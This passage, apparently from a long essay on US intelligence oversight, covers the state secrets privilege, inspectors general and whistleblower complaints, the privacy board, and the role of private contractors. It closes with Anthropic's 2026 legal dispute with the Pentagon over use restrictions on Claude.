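The government's best argument is that a trial without the secret evidence could be unfair to it. Suppose the FBI had good reasons for every investigation in Operation Flex but could not explain them without exposing an informant. A court that excluded the evidence and held a trial anyway might find the bureau liable for something it had not done. The privilege can also hurt the government. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), the Navy and two contractors blamed each other for the failure of a stealth aircraft project. The Supreme Court decided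 that too much of the evidence was secret for a reliable judgment, so neither side could collect from the other.

The Department of Justice also argues that judges should not examine privileged evidence even in private, because every additional reader increases the risk of a leak. It quotes a 2005 appeals court ruling that judges need not "play with fire". This argument is weaker, because FISA judges routinely read secret applications and judges in criminal cases review classified documents. In *Fazaga*, both lower courts had already read the government's classified explanations. Having a judge read a file in a secure room is much less risky than an open trial, and it is the best available protection against another mistake like the one in *Reynolds*.

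### Suits that got further

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had represented the losing side in *Clapper*, but it easily proved standing to challenge the collection of phone records because the Verizon order that Snowden leaked covered the ACLU's own phone service. In May 2015, the federal appeals court in New York ruled against the program in the ACLU's suit. A second appeals court agreed in 2020, in the criminal case of Basaaly Moalin.

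Official disclosure can also help plaintiffs. After the Senate published its summary of the CIA's interrogation program, two former prisoners and the family of a man who had died in CIA custody sued the psychologists who designed it, the same contractors whose testimony Zubaydah later sought. The government did not ask the court to dismiss the suit, and the psychologists settled in 2017. When an American named Gulet Mohamed challenged the no-fly list, a judge refused to dismiss the case on state secrets grounds, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Court Denies Motion to Dismiss State Secrets Case*.

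Agron Hasbajrami was one of the defendants whom the government had failed to notify about Section 702 surveillance. Agents arrested him at a New York airport in September 2011 as he set off for Pakistan, and he pleaded guilty to attempting to support terrorists. He was already serving a 15-year sentence when the government told him that this surveillance had contributed to the evidence. A judge let him withdraw his plea but allowed the evidence, so he pleaded guilty again and appealed.

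In 2019 the appeals court upheld the collection of his emails with foreigners but said searching the stored messages for an American, or for a permanent resident like him, raised a separate constitutional question. In an opinion published in January 2025, the trial court ruled that the FBI could and should have obtained a warrant, because the searches had taken place over many months with no emergency.

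Hasbajrami gained nothing in practice. The judge let prosecutors keep the evidence because agents in 2011 had followed court-approved rules in good faith, according to the Congressional Research Service. Lawfare notes that the opinion is the only one to require a warrant, and the FISA court has held the opposite. The appeals court heard arguments again on April 28, 2026, according to the ACLU (2026).

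### Deportation flights

Administrations of both parties have used the state secrets privilege (Michigan Public, 2025), but in March 2025 the Trump administration used it to avoid telling Judge James Boasberg when certain flights had left. Boasberg had ordered a halt to the deportation of Venezuelans under a wartime law and wanted the times so that he could tell whether officials had disobeyed him. NOTUS's *Trump Officials Invoked the 'State Secrets Privilege' to Block Courts* reports that the government replied that "no further information will be provided", in a filing supported by three senior officials. Flight-tracking websites had already published some of the details. If such a claim succeeds, a judge may be unable to establish whether the government has obeyed a court order.

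### Proposed reforms

In a civil case, unlike a criminal one, the government can withhold evidence that the other side needs and still win. Senators Edward Kennedy and Arlen Specter tried to change this in 2008 with a bill that would have required judges to examine the evidence themselves. Where possible, the government would have had to provide an unclassified substitute, such as a summary. If it refused, the judge would have decided the disputed point against it. In *Examining the State Secrets Privilege*, Fisher told Congress that the bill was "very thoughtful" and that legislators were the right people to set the rules. The Bush administration opposed the bill as an intrusion on the president's constitutional powers. Neither it nor later versions became law.

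That bill would have done little for people who cannot establish standing. Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal accepts complaints from people who cannot prove they were under surveillance. It can decide whether a practice would be lawful if the alleged facts were true. When it rejects a complaint, it says only that it has made no finding in the person's favor, so a terrorist cannot learn from the answer whether anyone is watching him. The tribunal did not rule against the intelligence agencies until 2015, about 15 years after it began work, in a case that relied on Snowden's disclosures.

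The Justice Department adopted its own limits on the state secrets privilege in 2009. The attorney general must approve each use of the privilege, and officials may not claim it to hide lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment. When the privilege blocks a suit with credible allegations of wrongdoing, the department is supposed to refer the allegations to an inspector general, who can read the files withheld from the plaintiff.

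## Inspectors general and the privacy board

Congress gave the CIA an independent inspector general in 1989, after the Iran-Contra affair. In 2010 Congress added the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, who can investigate matters that involve several agencies. The privacy board reviews how counterterrorism programs affect privacy and civil liberties. The inspectors general and the board are part of the executive branch, and President Trump has removed many of the people in these posts since January 2025.

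### How an inspector general works

The president nominates the inspectors general of the CIA and the intelligence community, and the Senate confirms them. By law, the choice should rest on integrity and ability, without regard to party. Only the president can remove them, and the president must give Congress the reasons 30 days in advance.

The Intelligence Community Inspector General's *Semiannual Report* (2026) describes the office's powers. The office has a right to question any employee or contractor of the intelligence agencies and to see any information it needs, whatever its classification or compartment. It can take testimony under oath, issue subpoenas and report suspected crimes to the attorney general. Twice a year it reports to the Director of National Intelligence, who has 30 days to send the report to the intelligence committees and may add comments.

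The Director of National Intelligence can stop the intelligence community's inspector general from starting or finishing an inquiry if the director decides this is necessary to protect "vital national security interests". The CIA's director has the same power over the CIA's inspector general. Either director must explain the decision to the congressional intelligence committees within seven days, so Congress learns of a formal block even if the public does not.

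An agency can also hold up an inquiry without formally blocking it. Christopher Fox, the current inspector general of the intelligence community, reported "substantive delays" in getting information between October 2025 and March 2026. His office cannot directly search most records held outside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. It has to request them from an agency's staff, who may work closely with, or even for, the people under investigation. The office issued no subpoenas in those six months. Its investigators cannot carry out search warrants or make arrests, and Fox has asked Congress to let them.

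Most of the work is routine. The office completed 11 investigations in that period and upheld the allegations fully in two and partly in a third. In one, a contractor had taken payment to get people project-management certificates without their taking the test. Six cases concerned alleged retaliation against whistleblowers, and the office partly upheld one. The public summaries are too short for an outsider to tell whether the other five claims were weak.

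### Urgent complaints

Congress created a special route for intelligence workers who want to tell it about serious wrongdoing involving classified information. It works as follows:

1. A current or former employee or contractor of an intelligence agency sends the inspector general a complaint and states an intention to tell Congress. The complaint must describe an "urgent concern", such as a serious abuse or violation of law in an intelligence activity. Otherwise the procedure ends.
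2. The inspector general has 14 calendar days to decide whether the complaint appears credible.
3. If it does, the inspector general forwards it to the Director of National Intelligence, who has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees.
4. If it does not, the complainant may still go to the committees, but must first get the director's instructions on how to contact them securely. The inspector general's published outline of the procedure shows no deadline for those instructions.

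Fox's office received seven such complaints in the six months to March 2026 and sent none of them to Congress. It decided that three did not meet the definition and that two came from people the law did not cover. One complainant withdrew, and one case was still open. Some of these decisions look easy, such as the one about the handling of an individual employment dispute. Others are harder to assess from outside. In one case, a former official had allegedly told a subordinate to spy on Americans. The inspector general found no records of the instruction and concluded that no spying had occurred.

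In another case, the office received new evidence after the 14 days had passed and said it might investigate further under its general powers. Two weeks is very little time to test an allegation about a secret program if the agency is slow to produce its records, though it may be enough to identify a workplace grievance.

### What inspectors have found

In January 2003 John Helgerson, the CIA's inspector general, began a review of the agency's interrogation program after the head of its clandestine service told him that officers had used unauthorized methods. His staff read the cables and watched the videotapes of interrogations. His report of May 2004 described an officer threatening a prisoner with an unloaded handgun and a power drill. The report also found that interrogators had used waterboarding, which simulates drowning, at least 83 times on Abu Zubaydah and 183 times on Khalid Sheikh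 Mohammed, who planned the September 11 attacks. CIA officers destroyed the tapes in 2005, so nobody can check the count for Zubaydah against them.

Helgerson also found that the interrogators' waterboarding differed from what the CIA had described to the Justice Department's lawyers. Jack Goldsmith, whose objections had helped change Stellar Wind a few weeks earlier, read the report and advised the CIA to suspend waterboarding. The leaders of the intelligence committees received the report in 2004, but the other members did not receive it until 2006. The public got a largely readable version only in 2009, through an ACLU lawsuit.

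The Justice Department's inspector general, Glenn Fine, published his review of national security letters in March 2007. The FBI uses these letters to demand phone, bank and credit records without asking a judge. Congress had ordered the review when it renewed the Patriot Act in 2006. Fine's staff examined 77 investigative files at four field offices and found that 17 of them contained a total of 22 possible violations that the bureau had not reported. The whole FBI had reported only 26 over the three years he studied. The bureau had also given Congress figures that understated its use of the letters.

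Fine's most serious finding concerned 739 "exigent letters" that FBI staff sent to three phone companies to obtain records immediately. Staff often claimed that there was an emergency and that a subpoena was on its way. In many cases there was no emergency, and nobody had requested a subpoena. The FBI banned the letters and set up a compliance office. Fine found no intentional lawbreaking in the cases he reviewed, and thought that poor training and supervision explained much of the misuse. Although his sample was small, it showed that the FBI's own reporting missed most violations.

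### What inspectors cannot do

Inspectors general can recommend changes but cannot order them. Fox's office had 84 recommendations outstanding at the end of March 2026. An agency head who rejects a recommendation may have to explain why to Congress.

Inspectors general have little authority to condemn a policy that government lawyers have approved. The law's definition of an urgent concern excludes "differences of opinions concerning public policy matters". John Helgerson, the CIA's inspector general, could show that interrogators had gone beyond the methods the lawyers had approved, but he could not withdraw the approval. In 2005 the Justice Department issued new opinions that again declared waterboarding lawful.

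Inspectors general are unelected, so they have good reason to leave policy choices to elected officials. But when a program is secret, the legal opinion behind it may be secret too, and may be as weak as John Yoo's opinions on Stellar Wind. If an inspector then reports that everyone followed the rules, Congress learns very little about whether the program should exist.

Agency heads can also put pressure on an inspector whose findings they dislike. In 2007 CIA director Michael Hayden ordered a review of inspector general John Helgerson's office after officers complained that it had treated them unfairly. Helgerson agreed to several changes, including an ombudsman to hear such complaints. Inspectors can be unfair, so someone should be able to check their work, but the head of an agency whose staff they are investigating is a poor choice for that role.

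### Atkinson and the Ukraine complaint

In August 2019 an intelligence officer complained that Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden, a likely opponent in the next election. Michael Atkinson, then the intelligence community's inspector general, found the complaint urgent and apparently credible and sent it to Joseph Maguire, the acting director of national intelligence.

Maguire did not forward the complaint to Congress within seven days. Justice Department lawyers advised on September 3 that the president's phone call was not an intelligence activity under the director's authority, so the law did not require Maguire to tell Congress. On September 9, Atkinson informed the House intelligence committee that the complaint existed. The White House released a record of the call and gave Congress the complaint later that month. The House impeached Trump in December, and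 the Senate acquitted him.

On April 3, 2020, Trump notified Congress that he was removing Atkinson because he had lost confidence in him. The removal would take effect after the required 30 days, but the administration immediately put Atkinson on leave, so he could not work during the notice period.

Six years later, Tulsi Gabbard, then Trump's Director of National Intelligence, accused Atkinson of helping to "manufacture a conspiracy". ODNI's *DNI Tulsi Gabbard Exposes Conspiracy Used by Congress to Impeach President Trump* (2026) accompanied a release of declassified interviews and testimony. Gabbard's office said that Atkinson had interviewed only four people, none with firsthand knowledge of the call, and had never asked for the transcript. It also said that the complainant had not told Atkinson's investigators about previously approaching Democratic staff of the House intelligence committee.

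The last point is a fair criticism of the complainant, and investigators should have had that information. The legal objection is also reasonable, since a president's conversation with a foreign leader is not obviously an intelligence activity. But Atkinson had 14 days to judge whether the complaint appeared credible, and he told Congress he had not established whether the alleged acts took place. The law did not require firsthand knowledge. The White House's record later showed that Trump had asked for the investigation.

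The dispute also showed that if a director can withhold a complaint because the Justice Department disagrees with the inspector general, the executive branch can keep Congress from learning of any complaint it thinks the law does not cover. Nearly 70 inspectors general wrote to the department in October 2019 to object to its opinion.

### The removals of January 2025

In 2022 Congress strengthened the notice requirement for removing most inspectors general, so that the president had to give detailed reasons for each removal. On January 24, 2025, the White House dismissed about 17 of them by email, effective immediately, citing only "changing priorities". They included the inspector general of the Defense Department, to which the NSA belongs.

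A new president might reasonably want to choose the inspectors general, and Ronald Reagan removed all of them when he took office in 1981, though he later reappointed some. Trump appointed Mark Greenblatt inspector general of the Interior Department in his first term and removed him in 2025. Greenblatt argued that inspectors general's independence came from "making them not swing with every change in political party". Brookings' *Why dismantling the PCLOB and CSRB threatens privacy and national security* quotes him calling the 2025 dismissals an existential threat to independent oversight.

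Eight of the dismissed inspectors sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that Trump had broken the law by ignoring the notice requirement, but she declined to reinstate them, reasoning that he could give notice and remove them 30 days later. A president can therefore violate the requirement with little consequence, and Congress loses the month it would have had to object. *Inspectors general are facing an identity crisis* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that former leaders of the inspectors' coordinating council have since proposed reforms to the council.

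### The complaint about Gabbard

In May 2025 someone filed an urgent complaint about the conduct of Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence. The acting inspector general found that one allegation did not appear credible and could not assess another. The complainant chose to go to Congress anyway, as the law allows, but doing so required security instructions from Gabbard.

The complaint did not reach Congress until February 2, 2026, when Fox made a heavily redacted version available to the Gang of Eight. *Attorney says Gabbard is holding up a complaint about her actions* (Klepper, 2026) reported both sides' accounts that day. The complainant's lawyer, Andrew Bakaj, said nothing justified keeping it from Congress for so long. Gabbard's press secretary denied any delay, called the complaint baseless, and said its classified details had made the review "substantially more difficult".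 The press secretary also pointed out that the inspector who found it not credible had started work under President Biden.

Gabbard had given Fox a different explanation. According to *Warner, Himes Demand Answers from DNI on Delayed Whistleblower Complaint* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office, Fox told Congress that Gabbard said her acting general counsel "had never informed" her that she still had to provide the instructions. She probably would not have needed that excuse if there had been no delay.

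Warner and Jim Himes, the senior Democrats on the intelligence committees, wrote to Gabbard on February 24 that the complainant still had no instructions. They also objected that her office had cited executive privilege in refusing to show the Gang of Eight the intelligence report behind the complaint. They called this unprecedented and asked whether Trump had claimed the privilege, which normally protects a president's private discussions with advisers. The press reported that the intelligence concerned a discussion about Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law, but Warner and Himes could not confirm this because they had not seen the report.

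The complaint may have been as weak as Gabbard's office said, but the procedure exists partly so that Congress can judge that for itself. It failed here because it depended on the accused person acting promptly. If the inspector general could issue the instructions, a director could not delay a complaint by doing nothing.

### The privacy board

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews counterterrorism laws and programs and advises the president and Congress. No more than three of its five members may belong to the same party. Members serve six-year terms and can stay for up to another year if nobody has replaced them, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). The board can see classified files and interview officials, but it cannot order an agency to change anything.

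Congress created the privacy board inside the White House in 2004 and made it an independent agency in 2007. It then had no members for several years. The Federation of American Scientists' *PCLOB Dormant* reports that President Obama at first nominated too few people to form a quorum, and that the Senate did not act even on those nominations. The board lost its quorum again in 2017. The Intercept's *The Government's Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal* (2017) reports that the board's members hurried to finish a classified study of the CIA before two of them left. Presidents and senators of both parties had weakened the board through neglect well before anyone fired its members.

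In January 2025 the White House told the privacy board's three Democratic members to resign and dismissed them when they refused. EPIC (2025) noted that the administration gave no reason. Sharon Bradford Franklin, who chaired the board, had already planned to leave. The other two, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. Only Beth Williams, a Republican, remained, and the board needs three members to conduct business. With fewer, it cannot open or close a project, though its staff can continue work that members approved earlier, according to The Record.

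### LeBlanc and Slaughter

The law on the privacy board does not say whether the president can remove its members without cause. The 2004 version said they served at the president's pleasure, but Congress dropped those words in 2007. Judge Reggie Walton, who once presided over the FISA court, ruled in May 2025 that Congress had meant to protect the members, and he ordered the board to reinstate LeBlanc and Felten. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* covers the case after that ruling.

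The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, suspended Walton's order on July 1. In *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025), three of its judges wrote that Congress must use clear language to limit the president's power to remove officials, and that the privacy board's statute had none. Courts had sometimes inferred a limit for bodies that decide cases, but the privacy board only studies and advises. Eleven members of Congress supported LeBlanc, arguing that at-will removal would undo the 2007 reforms, according to MLex's *President shouldn't be able to remove PCLOB members at will* (2025).

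The appeals court then put the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the firing of a member of the Federal Trade Commission. NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reported that on June 29, 2026, the justices ruled for Trump and struck down a 1935 precedent that had protected members of independent agencies. Law360's *High Court Strikes Down Presidential Firing Limits* summarizes the ruling as giving presidents "unlimited authority" to fire such officials. The Supreme Court has since declined to hear a similar challenge from a former member of the National Labor Relations Board.

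LeBlanc's case still appeared undecided in mid-November 2026, when *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) urged the appeals court to side with him. LeBlanc could argue that *Slaughter* does not apply to a board that only gives advice. But he would also have to persuade the judges that Congress protected the board's members from removal without saying so, which they have already called unlikely.

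### The case for letting presidents fire watchdogs

The appeals court also argued that letting the president remove officials makes government more accountable. Voters elect the president, who answers to them for the whole executive branch. The judges wrote that court orders keeping officials in place against the president's will "sever a key constitutional link between the People and their elected President". A watchdog whom nobody can remove might be lazy or partisan, and voters could do nothing about it. J. Edgar Hoover, who led the FBI and its predecessor for 48 years, shows how dangerous an official can become when presidents are reluctant to dismiss him.

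The comparison with Hoover is limited because he commanded thousands of agents, while the privacy board can only publish its views. The argument also depends on voters knowing what to hold the president accountable for. They may learn of an abuse in a secret program only if a watchdog reports it, and a president who can fire the watchdog first may never have to answer for it. Requiring the president to give Congress notice of a removal and the reasons for it is a sensible compromise, since it leaves the decision to the president and gives Congress time to ask what the official was investigating. The 2025 removals showed that this requirement needs a real penalty for violations.

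### The board now

PCLOB's *Events and Press* page names Williams as the only active board member in 2026. The board's staff have continued to publish reports. One concluded that the FBI's process for ranking domestic terrorism threats lacked rigor and had little effect on where the bureau put its resources. Another, the 2026 report on Section 702, found high compliance with the new rules on searches for Americans.

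That report may well be accurate, but Williams was publicly urging Congress to renew Section 702 in the same year, and the board had no other members to disagree. In 2023, when the board last reported on the program with a quorum, its members split three to two over whether a court should approve searches for information about Americans, and readers could compare the two sides' reasons.

Even if LeBlanc won, the board would lack a quorum. His term runs until January 2028, but Felten's right to remain expired in January 2026, so the board would have two members. Only the president can nominate the third member it would need.

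## Overseeing private contractors

Inspectors general and the privacy board examine government agencies, but private companies do much of the secret work. A company answers to an agency under a contract and to its owners for its profits. Its employees may work beside officials, hold the same clearances and do the same jobs, but several of the usual checks apply to them only indirectly.

### How much secret work companies do

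The most quoted figure is that contracts take 70 percent of the intelligence budget. It comes from slides presented in May 2007 by Terri Everett, a procurement official in the office of the Director of National Intelligence. *The Corporate Takeover of U.S. Intelligence* (Shorrock, 2007) first reported it. *ODNI Document Suggests a Larger Intelligence Budget* (Aftergood, 2007) inferred total spending of perhaps $60 billion a year from data hidden behind a bar chart in the same slides. Everett's office answered that the chart relied on "a small, anecdotal sample" of contracts, according to FAS's *ODNI Dismisses Inadvertent Release of Intel Budget Data*. The office also said that the slides covered contract awards and not the number of people working under contract, in a statement quoted in Shorrock's *How to get the attention of U.S. Intelligence*.

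The share of the budget spent on contracts is a poor measure of how much of the work contractors do, because contracts also pay for satellites and computers. In 2008 another official in that office put contractors at about 27 percent of the people doing the agencies' core work. There is less doubt that contracting grew after 2001. *Unveiling US Intel Spending And Contractors* (Waterman, 2007) reported that the NSA had cleared 41 contractor sites for classified work in 2002 and 1,265 in 2006.

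In 2010 The Washington Post's *Top Secret America* counted 1,931 companies working on counterterrorism, homeland security and intelligence. It estimated that 854,000 people held top-secret clearances, 265,000 of them contractors. The official count for October 2010, which the Federation of American Scientists published later, was 1,419,051. The newspaper's estimate was about 40 percent lower, so its figure for contractors may also be too low.

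Newer contractor figures are not much better. The agencies now give Congress an annual inventory of their core contractors. When the Government Accountability Office checked the inventories of eight civilian agencies in 2014, the agencies could not document the number of contract staff in more than a third of the sampled records.

### Where the checks weaken

The Freedom of Information Act covers records that an agency holds. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that the act did not cover a federally funded research group's data, even though the agency had a right to obtain them. A contractor's internal emails and training manuals are therefore usually out of reach unless the agency has copies. If it does, the company can still object to the release of unclassified material that it considers trade secrets or confidential business information. Since a 2019 Supreme Court decision, the government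 no longer has to show that release would cause the company substantial competitive harm in order to withhold such information.

An inspector general can also investigate contractors, but reports any misconduct to the head of an agency. The agency head can cancel a contract or bar someone from a project, but cannot discipline a contractor's employees.

Federal law reserves "inherently governmental" functions for officials. A 1998 statute defines these as functions so closely tied to the public interest that government employees must perform them, and procurement rules list the direction and control of intelligence operations among them. A contractor may still gather information, draft the analysis and recommend a course of action, as long as an official makes the decision. The rule does little if the official lacks the expertise to disagree with the recommendation. Citizens also have no practical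 way to enforce it, because they rarely know who did what.

Until 2018, contractors at the intelligence agencies had little statutory protection if they reported wrongdoing, a gap that still existed when Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked NSA documents. Congress then extended the ban on retaliation that covers the agencies' employees to contractors. They must take a complaint to an inspector general and cannot sue under that law. Retaliation may also be hard to prove, since an agency can tell a company that it no longer needs a particular person.

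### The interrogation psychologists

The CIA hired James Mitchell and Bruce Jessen in 2002 to help interrogate terrorism suspects. According to the Senate study of the CIA program, they had worked in an Air Force program that trained Americans to withstand capture, and neither had ever conducted a real interrogation. They proposed harsh interrogation methods and used them on prisoners. They also assessed whether the methods were working and whether prisoners were psychologically fit to undergo more.

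In 2005 the psychologists working on the CIA's detention and interrogation program formed a company. Its contract was worth more than $180 million if all options were exercised, and it received $81 million before the CIA ended the contract in 2009. By 2008 contractors made up 85 percent of the program's workforce. The Senate staff concluded that the psychologists had carried out inherently governmental functions, including judging the program's effectiveness. The psychologists had a strong financial interest in finding it effective.

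In 2007 the CIA agreed to indemnify the company and its employees against legal liability from the program, and it had paid out more than $1 million by the time of the Senate study. In August 2017, weeks before the trial was due to begin, the psychologists, Mitchell and Jessen, reached a confidential settlement in the lawsuit over the treatment of three prisoners. In a joint statement, they acknowledged helping to develop the program but said they had neither known of nor consented to the abuse of these three men.

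Their defense was that the CIA had made the decisions. Mitchell has also said that he and Jessen wanted to stop waterboarding Abu Zubaydah but headquarters insisted on continuing. That may be true, and it would make senior officials more culpable, but it would not excuse the men who carried out the order. In practice the psychologists answered only to the CIA, which relied on their expertise, used their assessments to defend the program, and had promised to cover their legal costs.

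### CACI at Abu Ghraib

The Army was short of interrogators in Iraq in 2003, so it hired civilians from CACI, a Virginia company, through an Interior Department contract for information technology. Some worked at the Abu Ghraib prison, where photographs published in 2004 showed Americans abusing detainees. Military courts convicted eleven soldiers, but prosecutors never charged anyone from CACI.

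Three Iraqi former detainees sued CACI in 2008. CACI argued that the Army had directed its interrogators and therefore bore any responsibility. If a jury had accepted this argument, the plaintiffs would have had almost nobody left to sue, because the government is immune from most claims over wartime detention. In April 2024, the first jury could not agree on a verdict. That November, a second jury found CACI liable for conspiring in the men's torture and mistreatment and awarded them $42 million (Fortune, 2024).

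A federal appeals court upheld the verdict by 2 votes to 1 in March 2026. Just Security explains that the majority thought American courts could hear the case partly because the United States, not Iraq, had controlled the prison. In June, the Supreme Court ruled in *Cisco Systems v. Doe* that courts may not create new rights to sue for human rights violations under the Alien Tort Statute, the 1789 law the men sued under. The justices left room for suits over a few eighteenth-century offenses, such as piracy. The men's lawyers argued that CACI's conduct resembled piracy, but on August 28 the appeals court overturned the verdict and ordered the case dismissed, according to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (2026).

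Eighteen years after the men filed their claim, the court ruled that they had no right to bring it, without finding that the jury had been wrong about CACI. Theirs was the only suit by victims of torture after September 11 to reach a trial, according to *Following Radical Supreme Court Ruling, Appeals Court Strikes Down Historic Verdict* (2026), a statement from the Center for Constitutional Rights, which represented them. State law offers little alternative, since another appeals court ruled in 2009 that it could not be used against contractors working under military command in a war.

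In 2009 Congress also barred contractors from interrogating prisoners in military custody, though the defense secretary can waive the ban for up to 60 days at a time. The ban is probably more useful than a damages award two decades later, but it does not cover the CIA.

### The telephone companies

Stellar Wind, the warrantless surveillance program begun in 2001, needed cooperation from companies that carried Americans' calls and emails. The government gave them letters stating that the president had authorized the work and that the attorney general considered it lawful. One letter cited the White House counsel instead, because it covered the weeks in 2004 when the Justice Department refused to certify the program. Qwest, a regional phone company, declined to supply call records without a court order, according to its former chief executive's lawyer.

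Federal law already barred companies from helping with wiretaps unless they had a court order or a written certification that the law did not require one. Customers could sue a company that cooperated without either, which gave its lawyers a reason to question requests. After The New York Times exposed the wiretapping, customers filed about 40 suits. In 2006, a judge ruled that the state secrets privilege did not require dismissing one of them, against AT&T.

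In July 2008 Congress ended the litigation with the same law that created Section 702. The law required courts to dismiss a suit if the attorney general certified that the company had been told in writing that the president had authorized the program and officials had found it lawful. The judge could check whether substantial evidence supported the certification, but not whether the surveillance had been legal. A court dismissed the cases in 2009, and an appeals court upheld the immunity in 2011.

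Supporters of immunity said the companies had acted in good faith after a terrorist attack and couldn't inspect secret legal opinions. They feared companies facing ruinous damages would refuse to help in the next emergency, and said customers should sue the government instead. Making companies pay for the government's mistake was unfair, but customers who later sued the government lost over standing, state secrets and the limits of FISA. Congress could have capped the damages while letting the suits establish whether the program was legal. It could also have made the government the defendant in place of the companies, but the Senate rejected a proposal to do so.

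### Buying data instead of asking a judge

An agency can also buy information from companies. A weather app, for instance, may record where a phone goes. The app's maker or an advertising firm sells the records to a data broker, which sells them to the government. A 1986 law generally bars phone and internet companies from giving customers' records to the government without legal process, but it does not cover most brokers.

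In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of someone's location history from a phone company. Government lawyers have concluded that the ruling does not apply to data that anyone can buy. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it bought phone location data covering the United States, and that its staff had received permission five times in two and a half years to search the American portion. The NSA has confirmed buying records of Americans' internet connections, though not the contents of their messages.

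The agencies point out that foreign governments and marketing companies can buy the same data, so a ban would handicap only the US government. But the government, unlike a marketing company, can arrest people, and few people who install a weather app know that an intelligence agency may buy their data. A panel advising the Director of National Intelligence reported in 2022 that the agencies did not fully know what they were buying and that the data could reveal intimate details of people's lives. In 2023, the Homeland Security inspector general found that three of the department's agencies had used purchased location data without the privacy reviews required by law.

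The House voted 219 to 199 in April 2024 to require a court order for such purchases, but the Senate never voted on the bill. Agencies can therefore still buy the data without a judge's approval, and the people it describes are not notified.

### Companies that refused

A company that receives a surveillance order knows about the surveillance and can challenge it, whereas the plaintiffs in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* had to guess whether they were being monitored. Few companies have done so. In August 2013 a FISA court judge noted that no company had ever contested an order for bulk phone records. One did a few months later, after Snowden's disclosures, and lost.

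Yahoo's unsuccessful challenge to warrantless surveillance orders in 2007 and 2008 showed how hard it is for a company to fight secret orders in court. Its lawyers could not see some of the government's classified evidence, and the company could not publicly acknowledge the case until 2013. Nicholas Merrill, who ran a small internet company in New York, had more success when he sued in 2004 over a national security letter that forbade him to tell anyone about it. The FBI eventually dropped its demand for records, and the litigation helped push Congress to let recipients challenge such letters in court. But Merrill could not describe everything the FBI had asked for until a judge allowed it 11 years after he sued.

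### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The largest recent test of whether a company can act as a check on the government concerns how the government may use a product it has bought. Intelligence and defense agencies have used Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, always prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025 the department told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

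The facts below come mainly from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. The formal designation followed on March 3.

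The Pentagon's main argument is that elected leaders and their appointees should decide how to defend the country, and that a supplier should not have a veto. Its spokesman said it had "no interest in using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans", which he noted was illegal, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said the company had proposed that the military call it in real time to request exceptions to one of the company's limits. A commander could reasonably object to that. Michael also said an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation, though the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to it.

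Amodei argued that AI made new kinds of surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". Surveillance can therefore be lawful without being acceptable. For example, an agency could legally buy millions of people's location records and have an AI system combine them into individual profiles, which would once have taken too many analysts. In a brief supporting Anthropic, the ACLU and CDT (2026), two civil liberties groups, warned of the danger of applying AI to the data that the Pentagon and other agencies collect. Anthropic also said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

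Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two procurement laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on August 27 that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair process, and misused a law meant to guard against sabotage by adversaries. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but found no evidence that Anthropic could alter or shut down Claude once the military had installed it. She also noted that Michael had written "I think we are very close here" the day after the formal designation.

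On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington voted 2 to 1 to uphold the designation under the second law. The majority thought Claude's restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Lin's ruling remained in effect at the time. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, warning that companies could now face punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United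 States Department of War*. Morse expected the court to grant it in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026).

Anthropic's refusal raised a public question about military surveillance while the contract was still under negotiation, earlier than most leaks or lawsuits have done. It was much weaker as a continuing check. The restrictions existed only on paper, and Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do, so it might never have learned of a violation. The Pentagon could also turn to competitors, and OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the break. Voters also had not chosen Anthropic's executives, who could change the company's limits as freely as they had set them. If Congress passed limits on domestic surveillance, they would bind every supplier and the agencies themselves.

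## How the abuses came to light

Most of the secret programs that broke the law ran for years before the public learned of them, whereas Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was public within days. News of the programs usually came from a leaker or a reporter, and in one case from a group of burglars.

### How long exposure took

The table shows the time from a program's start to the first public report of it, even an incomplete one. For SHAMROCK, the NSA's collection of telegrams, the start date used is August 1945. That date comes from the Church Committee's *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans*, which draws on Army papers that surfaced in 1976. The committee's main domestic report gives 1947.

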